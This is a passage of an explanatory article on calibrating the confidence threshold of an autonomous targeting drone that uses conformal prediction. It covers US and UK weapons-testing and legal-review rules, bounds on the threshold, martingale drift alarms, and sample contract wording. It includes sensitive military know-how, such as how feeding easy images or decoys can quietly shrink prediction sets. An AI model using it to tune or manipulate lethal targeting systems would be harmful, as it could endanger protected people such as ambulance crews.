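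Developers can do much of what either reading requires in advance. Because the threshold is a single number, they can run the same recorded images through the drone's software at every value the threshold might take. They couldn't do this for every network that retraining might produce. They also can't test every possible history of feedback, so the update rule needs its own trials, including some against people trying to manipulate it. The directive also says that changes to the "state transition matrix", which describes how a system moves between operating states, may require new operational testing of the whole system. Changing the step size might count as such a change.

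Senior officials must also approve most weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, as this drone does when its prediction set contains one label. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones and fall outside the earlier approval. If the officials approved an update rule and a range of thresholds, changing the threshold within that range should not require a new review. Adding an update rule to a drone they approved with a fixed threshold probably would require one.

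The deputy secretary can waive this senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the separate testing rules. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a law that covers notification of such waivers and adds provisions on legal reviews.

For AI testing in particular, the directive requires evidence that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so it clearly provides for changes after fielding. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes collecting the evidence for each system under explicit "assurance claims" and maintaining that assurance during operations. A coverage figure could be one such claim, and the team would then update the supporting evidence each time the threshold changed. The framework doesn't bind a programme by itself.

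### UK policy

British policy is more explicit about systems that learn in the field. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. If a system will change in use, for example through online learning, planning "should include how this will be controlled and assured for continuing confidence". For any AI intended for modification, "processes and procedures must be in place" to ensure its behaviour remains acceptable.

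Under JSP 936, when someone updates the AI, verification and validation "must include testing for both existing and new behaviours". This rule plausibly covers a threshold computed from feedback labels, because JSP 936 defines software to include "all relevant data". However, its example of an update is new training data, and an online conformal method doesn't retrain the network.

The hardest requirement for an online method to meet is that all data that influences the AI's output "must be kept under configuration management controls". Every feedback label influences the output, so a unit would need to record where each label came from, when it arrived and which threshold it produced. This is feasible on a server but difficult on a drone, which may not return with its records.

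JSP 936 also requires security analyses to consider poisoned data, but the parked trucks would pass a check for false labels because all their labels are true.

The policy calls itself an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools are still in development. Related guidance treats change as normal. The training card *Principles into Practice* lists online learning among the possible features of a controlled deployment, and the law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the Defence AI Centre's handbook, describes assurance as a repeated process. For aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) wants the safety case to include AI risks and the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify them. A drone's safety case should therefore not present 90% coverage as certain.

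### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon, means or method of warfare". A state must determine whether using the weapon "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

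Article 36 doesn't mention modifications or define "new". Few lawyers would call a drone a new weapon just because its threshold moved from 0.72 to 0.75. Replacing a fixed threshold with one that learns is a much stronger reason to call the weapon new, because it changes how the weapon separates lawful targets from protected vehicles.

A legal review based on test results at 0.72 supports conclusions about that setting only. The practical solution is to have lawyers review the update rule, the permitted range and the label source together, and again if any of these changes. JSP 936 similarly requires legal advice at the start of a project and at any relevant later stage.

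### Limits on the threshold

JSP 936 also requires measures to "constrain or bound the system's behaviours". A developer might respond by confining the threshold to a tested range, such as 0.72 to 0.88. The upper and lower limits affect the long-run proof very differently.

A ceiling on the threshold breaks the guarantee against too many misses, because the drone can no longer return every label when αₜ drops below zero. With a ceiling of 0.88, the drone never covers inflatable tanks that score 0.98. If they make up 24% of images, the miss rate stays at 24% even if the drone covers everything else. αₜ then falls by an average of 0.0007 per round, reaching about −7 after 10,000 rounds. If the decoys then disappeared, αₜ would take about 14,000 covered rounds to return to zero.

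A floor is much less harmful. Suppose the software never lets αₜ rise above its starting value of 0.1, which keeps the threshold at 0.72 or higher. Each update then leaves αₜ at or below the value the ordinary rule would have given it, so the sum in the proof becomes an inequality:

M − αT ≤ (α₁ − A)/γ ≤ (α₁ + γ)/γ,

where M is the number of misses in T rounds and A is the final level. At a step size of 0.005, the right side is 21, as before. But the limit now applies to any stretch of the record, because no stretch can begin with αₜ above 0.1. The drone can miss at most 31 of any 100 consecutive vehicles, whereas without the floor it could miss all 100 after a long easy period. The parked trucks no longer have any effect on a drone that starts at 0.72.

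The floor removes the other half of the guarantee, the upper limit on coverage, so coverage may settle well above 90% and operators may receive more images than the target requires. This seems a good trade for a weapon.

The limit must apply to αₜ itself. If the software lets αₜ climb to 0.3 during a quiet month and only keeps the threshold from falling below 0.72, the threshold won't move until new decoys have caused 45 misses.

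If the threshold would rise above the highest tested value, the drone should return every label. Under its rules, returning every label stops the engagement, so the behaviour stays bounded and the proof still holds. But a drone that stays in this state for long isn't useful, and Directive 3000.09 says that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Someone then has to recalibrate the drone or improve its classifier.

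### An alarm for a fixed threshold

Instead of updating continually, the software can keep one threshold until there is evidence that the data have changed. In 2003, Vovk and colleagues introduced the conformal test martingale, which can detect such a change. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. In a simple version, the software bets imaginary money that high scores have become more common.

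1. Compute the score of the new vehicle's true label and rank it among all the scores so far, including the calibration scores. The p-value is the share of these scores, counting the new one, that are at least as high. The software breaks ties at random.
2. Start with one unit of money. If the p-value is 0.1 or less, double the money. Otherwise multiply it by 8/9.
3. Sound the alarm if the money reaches 100.

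If the examples are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The game is then fair, because each bet multiplies the money by an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. By Ville's inequality, money that starts at 1 in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

For example, p-values of 0.45, 0.04, 0.62, 0.08 and 0.01 change the money from 1 to 0.89, then to 1.78, 1.58, 3.16 and 6.32. When the inflatable tanks arrive, the share of p-values at or below 0.1 rises from 10% to about 32%. The money then typically grows by 15% per labelled vehicle and reaches 100 after about 33 labelled vehicles. If reviewers label only one vehicle in 20, reaching 100 takes about 660 vehicles.

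The money shrinks during a quiet period, so the alarm then takes longer to go off. After 1,000 uneventful labels, the new decoys would take about 300 more labels to trigger it. A common remedy resets the money to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A false alarm is then certain to happen eventually, but with the alarm set at 10,000, the average wait for one is at least 10,000 labels, compared with about 65 to detect the inflatable tanks.

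Different versions use different information:

| What the software ranks or bets on | Labels needed | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the true label | true class | changes in appearance, class mix or identity that alter the scores |
| The same score, ranked only within its class | true class | changes within a class, ignoring the class mix |
| Whether the set missed | word of a miss or success | a miss rate above the target |
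| A score from the image alone, such as 1 minus the highest softmax output | none | visible changes that alter that score |

The label-free version could detect snow or a dirty lens, but not the inflatable tanks. It could also raise an alarm every evening when the light fades, even if the prediction sets are still adequate. The within-class version suits a drone with separate class thresholds, which still work when the class mix changes.

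The third version tests coverage directly. It doubles the money after a miss and multiplies it by 8/9 after a covered round. The chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 1% as long as the probability of a miss stays at or below 10% in every round, whatever else changes. Like the other labelled versions, it needs a fair sample of vehicles, because a strike record that leaves out misses can prevent the alarm from sounding.

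### Where the update happens

| | On the weapon | At unit or fleet level, with human release | Fixed threshold with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes the threshold | software, after each label | software proposes a value and an officer releases it | a team recalibrates after an alarm |
| Match with a tested version | only if testers covered the whole range | yes, if the team tests each release | yes, until the next recalibration |
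| Guarantee if conditions change | long-run coverage, with a label every round | the same, but looser because labels and releases take time | none until recalibration |
| Main weakness | easy vehicles can shrink the sets unseen | one bad release affects every drone | misses continue until the alarm sounds |

Updating the threshold on the weapon itself is the fastest way to respond to changing data, but a one-way munition is destroyed before it can use the label from its own strike. The design makes more sense for a reusable surveillance drone whose operator can identify vehicles during the flight.

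At fleet level, the software could propose a threshold each morning. The team would test it on a fixed set of images, including every ambulance image they have, and an officer would then release it with a version number. This fits the British rules on configuration control and gives someone a chance to ask why the prediction sets are shrinking after a week of suspiciously easy images of parked trucks.

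The officer's veto needs limits. If the officer refuses to lower the threshold, the only loss is efficiency, provided the software also holds αₜ at its old level. But a refusal to raise it breaks the long-run guarantee, as a ceiling on the threshold does, so every drone should then return all labels until the officer releases a higher threshold.

A fixed threshold with an alarm is easiest to test and explain, and it is probably the best choice when labels are scarce. Recalibration can use the labelled audit described earlier. Fleet-level updates with a floor seem better for a strike fleet that can identify nearly all the vehicles it engages. The two designs can be combined, with the same labels used for both the updates and the alarm.

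### Writing the requirement

A contract that requires only that "the system shall achieve 90% coverage" omits important details, including whether the average includes all vehicles or only ambulances, who establishes the true class, and what the drone does when nobody can establish it. The following sentences are illustrations and don't come from any standard.

1. Fleet-level updates: "In any 1,000 consecutive engagements across the fleet, at no more than 100 a night, prediction sets shall omit the true class at most 221 times. Reviewers shall identify each vehicle from second-drone video before the next night's flights. The software shall count any unidentified vehicle as a miss unless its set contained every label. If a whole night's identifications are missing, every drone shall return all labels until they resume."
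2. Ambulances with a fixed threshold: "With 95% confidence, prediction sets shall contain 'ambulance' for at least 90% of the ambulances that the attack drone's camera sees in its assigned sector. The evidence shall be a random sample of at least 49 such ambulances, which reviewers have identified from close-range video within the past 14 days. When the sample is older than that, the drone shall add 'ambulance' to every set."
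3. A coverage alarm: "For vehicles that the software selects at random from all those it classifies, the alarm shall have at most a 1% chance of ever sounding while the probability of a miss is 10% or less in every round. Reviewers shall supply the true class from surveillance video within 24 hours. After an alarm, or after 48 hours without labels, the drone shall refer every engagement to an operator."

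The first requirement assumes a 10% target, a step size of 0.005 and a floor that keeps αₜ at or below 0.1. The target allows 100 misses in 1,000 engagements, and the bound adds 21. If labels arrive up to 100 engagements late, another 100 misses can go undetected, for a worst case of 221. Normal performance should be much closer to 100 misses. A procurement office may object to a 90% target that guarantees only about 78% over 1,000 engagements. With immediate labels the guarantee would be about 88%, so most of the shortfall comes from waiting until morning for the labels.
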